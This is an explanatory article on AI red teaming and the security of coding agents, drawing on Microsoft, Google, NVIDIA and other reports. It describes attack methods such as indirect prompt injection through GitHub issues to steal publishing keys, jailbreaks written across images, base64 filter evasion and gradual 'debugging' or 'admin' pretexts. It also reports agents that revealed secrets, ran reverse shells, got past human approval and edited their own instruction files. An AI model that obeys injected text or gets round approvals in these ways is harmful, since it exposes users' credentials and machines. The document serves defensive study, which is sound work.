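# AI red teams and the use of coding agents in security work

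## Background on red teams, language models and coding agents

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system with its owner's permission, to find failures the owner should fix. A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks over many steps, using files, a command line and other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Security practitioners use coding agents to search software for flaws. Red teams also attack the agents themselves, because someone who hijacked one could run commands on a programmer's machine.

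### From war games to computer security

"Red team" began as a military term. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. The more familiar explanation, which *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) repeats, is that American planners chose red for the Soviet Union. Both can be true, because red had been the enemy's colour in Prussian games for more than a century by the time the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US government with a red side that played the Soviets.

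The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, uses a much broader definition in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It defines a red team as one that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Some teams play an adversary, some argue as devil's advocates, and some are boards of experienced outsiders. Security testing is work for the teams that play an adversary, and the board includes attacks on computer systems among the settings where they operate. The board's chairman called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy, and others were so far removed from decision-makers that nobody used their work.

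In computing, an early and well-documented case is Multics, an operating system for large shared computers. Karger and Schell, both then US Air Force officers, evaluated its security from March 1972 to June 1973 and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). The Air Force had proposed a project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell, the vendor, had declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. According to Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, the evaluation was meant to provide evidence that it was not. The testers planted a trap door, a concealed way past the system's protections, in the development machine at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report contained a hint. The evaluation led to a programme of security improvements,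 which every Multics customer received as part of the standard product.

Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with pioneering security red teams in the 1980s, but Karger and Schell had done this kind of work a decade earlier. Security people distinguish a red team exercise from a penetration test. Both are authorised attacks, but the defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming, while a red team attacks without warning them and may also try to deceive staff or walk into the building.

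Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, but few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. The term now covers quite different jobs, which in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) include testing for security holes, auditing for discriminatory decisions and searching for harmful output.

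Conventional security testers and AI testers have mostly worked apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams. No paper on conventional teams described an attack on an AI component. Every paper on AI teams did, but none described scanning a system for weak points or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do in practice. Still, Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge, because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system whether or not it is AI. Their opponents hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and rules for testers. Coding agents strengthen the case for merging, because an attacker can use a sentence in a file to make an agent run a command on a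 machine.

### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works. Software converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The context window is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call to the model.

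A language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness to act. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer of software that provides the model's tools and manages its context. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or read a file. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Because the harness performs the actions, they run with the privileges it has on the user's machine.

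The first prompt contains more than the user's request. In Codex, it also includes model-specific instructions, tool definitions, a description of the current permissions, the user's standing instructions and the current working directory. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Each later prompt repeats the previous one exactly and adds to its end, so a line added at the second step is still there at the twentieth.

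Anthropic illustrates the loop with a small task. A programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The table follows the task one pass at a time and adds a column showing who could have written each piece of incoming text.

| Pass | What the model requests | What enters the context | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | The request, built-in instructions, tool definitions, the project's instruction file | The user, Anthropic, whoever wrote the instruction file |
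| 1 | Run the test suite | Test output with three failures | The project's contributors, and the authors of any library whose messages appear in the output |
| 2 | Read auth.ts and the file with its tests | The full text of both files, comments included | Everyone who ever contributed to those files |
| 3 | Edit auth.ts, then run the tests again | Confirmation of the edit, and output with three passes | The harness; for the output, the same people as in pass 1 |
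| 4 | Nothing; the model replies that the bug is gone | The loop ends | The model |

In a private project with two trusted colleagues, the last column is harmless. In an open-source project, it includes strangers from the first row on, because a copied repository may include its own instruction file. Longer tasks can also bring in text from web searches, bug reports, and outside services that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to an agent. Running the tests carries a separate risk because the command executes whatever code the project and its libraries contain, regardless of how the model interprets the text.

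Permissions control some of this. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command, so the programmer in the example would approve the first test run, the edit and the second test run. The agent can read the project's own files without approval, which is how most of the strangers' text gets in. In Auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking the user. The harness can undo file edits from snapshots it takes beforehand, but not changes to a remote database.

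Codex also uses a sandbox, an environment that enforces limits on what a program can read, write or reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

When a long session nearly fills the context window, the harness replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, so a user who typed "do not touch the production database" at the start cannot count on that sentence being in the prompt three hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in the project's instruction file, which the harness reinserts with every request.

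### Terms from security and from AI

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. The classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the data fits. Karger and Schell point out that this mistake is hard to avoid in C, whereas a programmer would have to work hard to make it in PL/I, the language of Multics.

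An *exploit* is an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. For a buffer overflow, that means data long enough to spill into neighbouring memory and arranged so that the processor executes part of it. A *proof of concept* shows that an attack works, normally without doing the damage. The Multics trap door was a proof of concept that its makers had disarmed, and changing one instruction would have made it malicious.

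*CVE* stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws that gives each one an identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-39861 is a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox. It is one of two that the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, cites in a 2026 brief on coding agents.

In a *bug bounty*, an organisation pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, under published rules about what they may attack. An online shop might pay a researcher who shows that changing a number in a web address brings up another customer's invoice. In a *capture-the-flag contest*, competitors try to break into systems that the organisers have made vulnerable on purpose. A typical task is a small website with a planted flaw and a secret string, the flag, in its database. Competitors submit the string to prove that they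 got in. Each task has a known answer, unlike a search for vulnerabilities in real software.

The remaining terms apply to language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a model that declines to explain how to make a poison might give the recipe when the user asks for it as a scene in a novel. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, as when a customer tells an airline's chatbot to disregard the refund policy and approve a payment. Jailbreaks and direct injections can look alike, but a jailbreak works against the restrictions that the developer trained into the model, while a direct injection works against the instructions of whoever built the application.

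An injection is indirect when the attacker places it in material that the model will read while working for someone else. In May 2026, news broke that the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, had added an instruction to the project telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The victims would be programmers who had typed nothing unusual. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not.

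Programmers can often repair an ordinary vulnerability with a small change to the code. Prompt injection is harder to fix because the user's request and a stranger's text reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. Roles mark which messages should count for more, but the model has to weigh them correctly each time, whereas an operating system enforces a file permission. Sinha and colleagues write that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and that researchers have made little progress on images crafted to fool classifiers after more than a decade of work. Conventional security has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry responds to these by blocking known attacks and adding safeguards that make attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that stay safe when the model fails.

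### Instrument and target

In security work, coding agents are both tools and targets. A practitioner can point an agent at a body of code and ask it to find vulnerabilities, write a proof of concept or draft a repair. Red teams also test whether someone who controls a file, a web page or a tool's output can make an agent act against its user.

An agent can be in both positions at once. When the AI Now Institute asked Claude Code and Codex to review a third-party library for security problems, text that its researchers had planted in the library led both agents to run a malicious program on the host machine. This proof of concept shows that the attack is possible under the settings the institute chose, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. The conditions were ordinary, though. Reviewing strangers' code is a large part of what security practitioners want these tools for, and the agent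 has to read that code to review it.

By 2026 many programmers used coding agents every day. According to the AI Now Institute, a March 2026 survey by *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers, found that nearly half of the people who use AI agents use Claude Code for complex coding tasks. The figure excludes programmers who don't use agents. Claude Code is also available outside the terminal, in a desktop app, code editors, the workplace chat service Slack and the automated pipelines that build and test software, where there may be nobody watching to approve a command. Vendors now promote coding agents for defence too. Anthropic does so through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Patch the Planet, a June 2026 initiative that offers maintainers of open-source projects help analysing and repairing their code.

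## What an AI red team is and how it assesses a system

Microsoft describes AI red teaming as probing AI systems for security vulnerabilities and for safety risks that could harm users. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as unstructured, adversarial testing for risks that standard evaluations might miss. Both descriptions fit an authorised attack on the owner's behalf. Security failures give someone access to data or machines they are not allowed to use. Harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on committing a crime, is a safety failure and often involves no break-in.

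### How red teaming differs from other tests

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads and summarises a person's email. A penetration tester would look for a way in through the login page, the servers and the database, and might never send the assistant a message. An AI red team would also attack the login page if that were the easiest route to the email, but it would spend much of its time testing how the assistant handles text from strangers.

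AI red teaming and penetration testing are becoming more alike. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article by a law firm that assesses AI products, likens the testing of agents to an end-to-end security assessment. The version on Mondaq calls it "full-scope penetration testing". Surprise separates a conventional red team from a penetration test, but it matters less with AI because a team that attacks an unreleased model has no defenders to surprise.

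A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The company could run one on the model behind its assistant and compare the score with those of other models. But *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, points out that a benchmark only measures harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort and doesn't make models easy to compare, but it can find a kind of harm that no dataset contains. Benchmark designers can then write questions about it.

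An audit checks a system against requirements written in advance, such as the company's privacy policy limit on how long the assistant may keep mail. If the auditor finds that the system meets every requirement, the result is complete. A red team that finds nothing has learned less, because it might have found something with another week of trying.

A bug bounty draws many outsiders with different approaches, but they decide where to look, so the company doesn't know which parts of the assistant nobody tested. A red team can at least give the company a list of the attacks that failed.

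### Three hard cases

A system can also fail users who mean no harm, and "attack" is a poor word for those cases. Microsoft's team tests for them by playing such users. In one operation, its testers held long conversations with a chatbot as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

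Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when a determined attacker extracts it. That seems right, since innocent users have no warning and far outnumber attackers. So "attack" has to cover any deliberate attempt to make the system fail, including by behaving like an ordinary customer. A real customer who causes the same failure by accident isn't red teaming. The image test is close to benchmarking, because it measures a tendency by running fixed prompts many times.

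Public attack contests are harder to classify. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US standards agency NIST, describes one that the company Gray Swan hosted and NIST helped to analyse. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. The agents ran on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

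The entrants were invited to attack the models, and they produced failures that developers could study. But the organisers chose the scenarios, so the entrants didn't have to work out which harms mattered for a particular product, and they competed instead of following a common plan. The results also compare models, as a benchmark normally does. Models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't uniformly safer. NIST values contests because people adapt their attacks to each target, whereas a fixed set of prompts becomes outdated. The contest can reasonably be called a red-teaming exercise that also serves as a benchmark, but it doesn't replace a team that studies one product closely.

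Some groups called red teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, measure what a model can do. If they find that a model is good at breaking into computers, its developer has learned something important, but there may be no flaw to fix, because the skill is often the same one customers use to secure their code.

One of Microsoft's operations contains both kinds of work. The testers wanted to know whether a leading language model could run telephone scams by itself. They got the model to accept the task with a prompt saying that nobody would be harmed, and added advice on persuasion. Then they connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. The model's acceptance of the task is a failure of its safety training, which the developer can work on, while its persuasiveness is a capability. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the result as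 a proof of concept and report no trial on real victims. The operation showed that someone could build such a system, but didn't measure how many people it would fool.

Under the definition used here, a capability team is red teaming when it tries to get past a model's safeguards, and evaluating when it measures what the model can do with the safeguards off. The Defense Science Board's much broader definition would cover both, because either result can contradict a developer's assumptions about what it is about to release.

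### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack into parts. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the red team imitates, hostile or not. A *tactic* is a broad stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance, and a *technique* is a method used in that stage, such as a jailbreak. The *procedure* is the list of steps needed to repeat the attack. The *weakness* is what made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. Where it can, the team labels tactics and techniques with entries from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods from the non-profit MITRE.

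Their worked example is an email assistant like the one above. A scammer sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to put a malicious link in its output. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the harness adds the scammer's email to the prompt, and the model may follow the instruction. The link might steal data or install malware once the user clicks it. The scammer needs only the victim's email address, not an account or password.

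The table sets this beside two real operations from the same paper.

| Part | Email assistant (invented example) | Image jailbreak | Video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's mail | Model that takes an image and text and replies in text | AI application that processes uploaded videos |
| Actor | Scammer | Hostile user | Hostile user |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | Instructions written across an image | Scan of the services in use, then a crafted video file |
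| Weakness | Model confuses data with instructions | Insufficient safety training | Outdated software component |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Content that could help with illegal activity | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

The last column shows a flaw in conventional software rather than an attack on a model. The video service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component, with a flaw that could let attackers make the server send requests to internal machines they couldn't reach themselves. The service's owners updated the component and moved it to an environment without network access. A team that tested only the model would have missed this flaw, which a conventional security tester would have recognised at once.

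Separating weakness from impact also helps when people argue about repairs. In the email example, the owner could filter incoming mail, train the model to resist stray instructions, or stop the assistant from displaying links. Only the last works once the model has been fooled. Microsoft's diagram of the scheme allows for several weaknesses in one attack and several repairs for one weakness. The red team identifies the risks, and product teams develop the repairs.

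### The course of an assessment

Testers first agree on limits with the system's owner. In the work Mondaq describes, they settle which accounts and data they may use, which actions are forbidden, when they must stop, and whom to call about an urgent finding. Google's AI Red Team may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). Its members may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they may not touch real customer data even when they find a way to it. They create synthetic accounts to attack instead.

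**Choosing the impacts.** Microsoft's team first identifies the harm that would matter most, then asks how someone might cause it. The potential harm depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and the second use could do much more damage. Some attacks also require the model to have a particular capability. Large models can often read base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to use it to get instructions past a filter. If a small model can't read base64, testing it for this attack is probably a waste of time.

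Google's red team starts by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then thinks through the steps they would take. Microsoft's starts from the impact. The two approaches overlap because an attacker's goal is the impact they want to cause. Google's has the advantage of excluding attackers who could never get near the system, while Microsoft's can include harm that nobody intended.

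The team then maps what the system is connected to and what it can do, which may differ from what the product team believes. According to Mondaq, a convenience feature, such as letting an agent inspect files or install a helper program, may let it run almost any command. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that testers could often learn about a system's architecture and capabilities just by asking it, and that many of their most damaging attacks depended on such details.

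The team can also work backwards from a chosen impact. For the email assistant, suppose that impact is a stranger getting hold of private mail. The assistant must be able to read private mail, which is its purpose. It must also have a way to send information out, perhaps through a link, an image that loads from an outside server, or a reply sent in the user's name. And the stranger's text must reach the model. The map should show whether these conditions hold. If the assistant can't send anything out, the team can drop this path and avoid spending a week writing injections.

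**Trying simple attacks first.** Some published attacks use gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well or better. They cite a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The people who made the pages had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

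The image jailbreak in the table was just as simple and required no knowledge of the model's internals. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when testers wrote malicious instructions across a picture. The paper gives no success rate for either method.

A red team can chain weaknesses together, and one that looks minor can matter a great deal when it supplies what the next step needs. In one Microsoft operation, the testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system generate a script that called those functions. Finally, they executed the script, which carried private user data out of the system.

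The names of some internal functions are hardly worth reporting on their own, and a system that writes a script may be doing its job, but the combination caused harm. The testers wrote every injection by hand. Google's AI Red Team sometimes combines its work with that of its conventional colleagues, who first break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can reach a target further in. Fabian and Rosenblatt justify this by arguing that real attackers ignore the boundaries between an organisation's teams.

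A conventional exploit normally works every time on the same version of a program, but a prompt that succeeds against an AI system once may fail the next time. Testers therefore have to record the wording, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues list further difficulties with harmful content. Testers may not know why a prompt worked or how likely a similar one is to cause the same harm, and they need a detailed policy to decide whether the output counts as harmful.

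Google requires its red team to keep a detailed log of everything it does in an exercise. The log protects the red teamers if someone later questions their actions, and it lets defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders compare the log with what the defenders noticed.

Google's team writes up its exercises as attack narratives that show the affected teams what the attacker did and how well detection and prevention worked. A usable report also separates what the testers did from what they expect would work. In the assessment that Mondaq describes, the testers got an agent to write a plan for attacking its own environment but did not carry it out. They reasonably reported as their finding that the agent would write such a plan, but this doesn't establish that the plan would have succeeded.

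### Eight lessons, and what teams reported in 2026

Microsoft's AI red team at first concentrated on conventional security flaws and on attacks against older kinds of machine learning. Chatbots and assistants changed the work after 2022, and an increasing share of operations looked for harmful content. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products since 2021. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them:

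1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. An attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients.
3. Red teaming is a different job from safety benchmarking.
4. Automation lets a team cover more risks.
5. People remain essential, above all for judgement.
6. Harms such as bias and toxic content are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
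8. Nobody will ever finish securing AI systems.

The fourth and fifth lessons are that automation helps red teams cover more risks and that the work still needs people. The team built PyRIT, an open-source program that generates attacks and scores the replies, because manual testing could no longer keep up with the number of products. A model can score simple things such as hate speech, but the team had to ask specialists about medicine, weapons and cybersecurity. It also needed people who knew other languages and cultures, although this was less of a problem than expected in one test of the Phi-3.5 models. Their developers had done the safety training only in English, yet the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

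The eighth lesson includes a forecast that prompt injection will follow the path of the buffer overflow, which still exists but which programmers have largely brought under control. The reasoning is that defenders win when an attack costs more than it earns, so repeated rounds of attack and repair can make a system safe enough without making it perfect. Nothing published in 2026 suggests that prompt injection is under control yet. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. Microsoft's own testers still found it the most reliable way into an agent.

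That last result comes from 12 months of operations against agents in real use. Microsoft had published a list of the ways agents fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews and forecasts. In June 2026 it revised the list in the light of what its red team had met. Some predictions held up, others turned out to be false, and Microsoft added seven categories:

- *Supply chain compromise*: the agent takes in a plugin or tool description in which someone has placed instructions. No program file has to change.
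- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task steer the agent towards a different end.
- *Trust escalation between agents*: one agent claims a rank or permission it doesn't have, and the agent that hands out work believes it.
- *Visual attacks*: an agent that operates a computer through the screen reads text too small for a person to notice.
- *Session contamination*: material from early in a session biases what the agent does much later.
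- *Abuse of MCP and plugins*: for example, one malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.
- *Disclosure of capabilities*: the agent reveals its tools, its built-in instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission.

Microsoft's testers got past human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. In several of their attacks, the agent stole data or moved into other systems without anyone doing anything after starting it. Session contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked wrong. Testing the model alone won't reveal such failures because they arise over a whole task and depend on the tools and permissions around the model. Microsoft's article ranks the failures with phrases such as "very high frequency" but gives no counts, so the order is informative but the rates are unknown.

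Some of the pressure for the revision came from outside Microsoft. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Its marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins. Software that uses MCP accounted for 99 CVE entries in 2025.

Google described a similar range of work. Its AI Red Team concentrates on security, while a separate Content Adversarial Red Team covers subjects such as child safety. The content team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. A Google "exercise" and a Microsoft "operation" may involve very different amounts of work, so the totals can't be reliably compared.

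By August 2026, the head of Google's red teams was arguing that red teams should build their own attacking agents for the conventional side of their work. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, thinks the biggest blind spot for defenders is an attacker who uses agents, because an agent may finish before a human analyst has opened the alert. He wants teams to start by building agents for single stages, such as reconnaissance, and join them up over successive exercises. He admits there is little evidence so far about what real attackers are building. His case rests partly on a forecast that models anyone can download and modify will match the current cyber skills of the leading models within six to twelve months.

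### How much the work has grown

Most figures on the demand for testing come from companies that sell it. HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, counted 1,121 customer programmes with AI in scope that year, an increase of 270%. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* defines the same number more loosely, as programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid report about AI. Under the looser definition, a company that never invited anyone to attack its chatbot would count if it received one valid report about it.

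A year later, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years. A rise of 270% in one year is nearly a quadrupling, so the two figures almost certainly come from different counts. Together they support only the conclusion that the number is rising.

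Valid reports about AI rose by 222% in two years, according to HackerOne (2026). Reports of leaked system prompts, the built-in instructions that a developer gives a model, grew by 557%, those of misinformation by 455%, and those of applications that mishandle a model's output by 264%. A system prompt leaked from a simple chatbot is mostly an embarrassment, but one leaked from an agent can show an attacker how the system works. The percentages don't distinguish between these cases, and without the underlying counts a reader can't tell whether 557% means dozens of extra reports or thousands.

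Bounty hunting has also grown overall. According to Sprague, valid reports of every kind have grown 1.9 times since January 2025, and submissions have grown 2.8 times. Part of the rise in AI reports may therefore reflect more people looking, with better tools, rather than more flaws in AI products. These figures also mean that the valid share of submissions has fallen by about a third.

Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) summarises data from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. About one in three findings in AI applications had a high-risk rating, compared with about one in eight in other systems. The share was 2.7 times as high for AI applications, a gap that had lasted for two years. Customers had resolved only 38.4% of the serious AI findings, the lowest rate for any kind of system, although it had nearly doubled in a year. The gap might be smaller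 across all AI products, because companies choose what Cobalt tests and may well pick the AI features that already worry them.

Companies still report uneven testing of their AI systems. In a survey HackerOne (2026) published in March, 94% of respondents said they ran more AI systems than a year earlier, and 66% said they formally tested at least 61% of their systems.

### The charge of security theatre

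"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Majumdar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, for the complaint that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging an assessment. A company can therefore spend a few hours typing offensive prompts into a chatbot and say it has red teamed its product. Majumdar and colleagues add that the exercise is only a performance unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

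They object mainly to the narrow focus on models. They regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. It would continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the owner retires the system. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where people will use the product would take part. They think testing a system that a company has already built comes too late to challenge the assumptions behind it.

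Practitioners largely accept the point about models. Majumdar and colleagues cite Bullwinkel and colleagues to support it, and Microsoft's team has built its method around whole systems. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. The criticism still applies to a developer that tests a model on its own and presents the result as evidence about every product that will contain it.

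Practitioners have partly addressed the lack of definition. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their scheme as a step towards a common format and say that standardisation is still an open question. The scheme makes a single finding easier to understand and compare, but it doesn't show how much testing is enough or what the team left untested, which a sceptic would most like to know.

Google's comparison of the attackers' log with the defenders' alerts is a check against security theatre, because it can show that the defenders missed an attack. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* mentions a tool, RAMPART, that turns findings into tests engineers can rerun after each change. Both practices make it harder to hold an exercise and forget about it, but they mainly reassure people inside the company. Outsiders can't tell from published totals, such as 100 products tested or 350 exercises held, how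 many serious flaws the teams found or how many remain.

The critics' proposals also conflict with each other. Majumdar and colleagues want clearer standards, but they also want a red team to question everything from the business case to the disposal of old data, and a broader job makes it harder to tell whether a team has done it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, treats AI red teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing and evaluation, a position Majumdar and colleagues endorse. Under this approach, the red team can keep a narrow task, provided somebody else in the organisation has the authority to ask whether the product should exist.

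## What red teams find in coding agents

A coding agent reads text from strangers, runs commands, and has a developer's credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys to other systems. Few other programs do all three. A web browser reads strangers' pages, but its designers keep those pages from running commands on the machine. A build server runs commands and holds keys, but it follows a script its owner wrote in advance. Text from a stranger can change which commands a coding agent runs while the agent has access to the developer's credentials.

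### Why two capabilities are safer than three

Microsoft (2026) recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an automated agent should never be able to do all three of the following at once: process untrusted input, reach secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison calls a very similar combination the "lethal trifecta", and the security firm Praetorian applies that phrase to Claude Code in *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*.

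Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, can start a program whenever someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or a request. The program runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and the runner may hold the keys for publishing the project's releases. If the program is a coding agent that sorts new issues, an attacker can open an issue containing a hidden instruction to find the publishing key and post it in a comment.

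As with the theft of mail from the email assistant, this attack fails if any one capability is missing. If the agent reads only the maintainers' issues, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If the runner holds no keys, an agent that follows the instruction has no key to post. And if the agent can't post comments, change files or contact other machines, it may read the key but can't send it off the runner.

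An agent with only two capabilities can still do damage. Microsoft found someone testing injections on a copy of a large documentation project, where a bot could search files, read them and propose changes. An issue disguised as a feature request got the bot to add hidden code to a page. On a live site, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions, and the attack needed none of the project's secrets. But a maintainer or an automated step would have had to accept the change first.

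Praetorian argues that agents need all three capabilities by design. That is mostly true of a programmer's own agent, which has to read libraries, use accounts and edit code, but less true of an automated pipeline, because an agent that only labels issues doesn't need a publishing key.

### Four failures that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Its report, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes four failures usually found in the exploitable agents. Most of the agents were connected to a chat service, so testers could often attack by sending a message. NVIDIA does not give the number of agents assessed or of successful attacks.

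| Failure | How testers used it | Consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access control | They messaged agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network | Misuse of those employees' access, and often theft of the credentials | Answer only named users, and match the agent's rights to those of the person asking |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | They got the agent to run a script, install a package or write to a file that another program executes | Control of the environment the agent runs in | Isolate command execution, and block writes outside a folder from which nothing runs |
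| Open outbound network | They had the agent's machine connect to one of their own | Stolen data, and a direct command line on the machine | Block outbound traffic except to a short list of addresses |
| Exposed secrets | They got the agent to reveal keys stored in files, command history and the settings that programs receive at startup | Credentials that work outside the agent | Keep keys in a separate manager, and issue short-lived ones for each task |

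NVIDIA says two of these controls slowed its testers. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test, and NVIDIA puts access control first in its rough ranking of defences. Blocking outbound traffic also helped because it prevented reverse shells, in which the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. The testers instead had to do everything through the agent, which meant keeping the conversation on course, getting past filters on its output, and restarting the session whenever it began to refuse. The evidence for the other two controls is what testers exploited where those controls were missing.

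Blocking the network did not protect the secrets, because the model could still read them and reveal them in the chat. The testers asked for legitimate-looking jobs that they knew would produce errors, and over several messages they pretended to discover that the errors were related to the keys. The agent then displayed the keys. NVIDIA calls this gradual approach "frog-boiling".

NVIDIA reports that agents regularly complied when testers gave a simple pretext, saying they were "debugging" or were "admin users". One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. In other cases, testers had the agent edit its own memory or AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file, so that the pretext would stay in its context.

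Debugging is a good pretext because much of what an attacker wants looks like ordinary debugging work. An agent that sees only the conversation can't check who is typing. Access control can stop this attack before the model has to judge the request, at least when the attacker is sending the messages. It doesn't stop a pretext in a file that an authorised user asks the agent to read.

### The Black Hat findings

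In August 2026 Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at Black Hat, a security conference. He had tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). A single GitHub issue could start such an attack, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). All three flaws were in the harness, where one component labelled something safe and a later component acted on that label with more power than the label was meant to cover.

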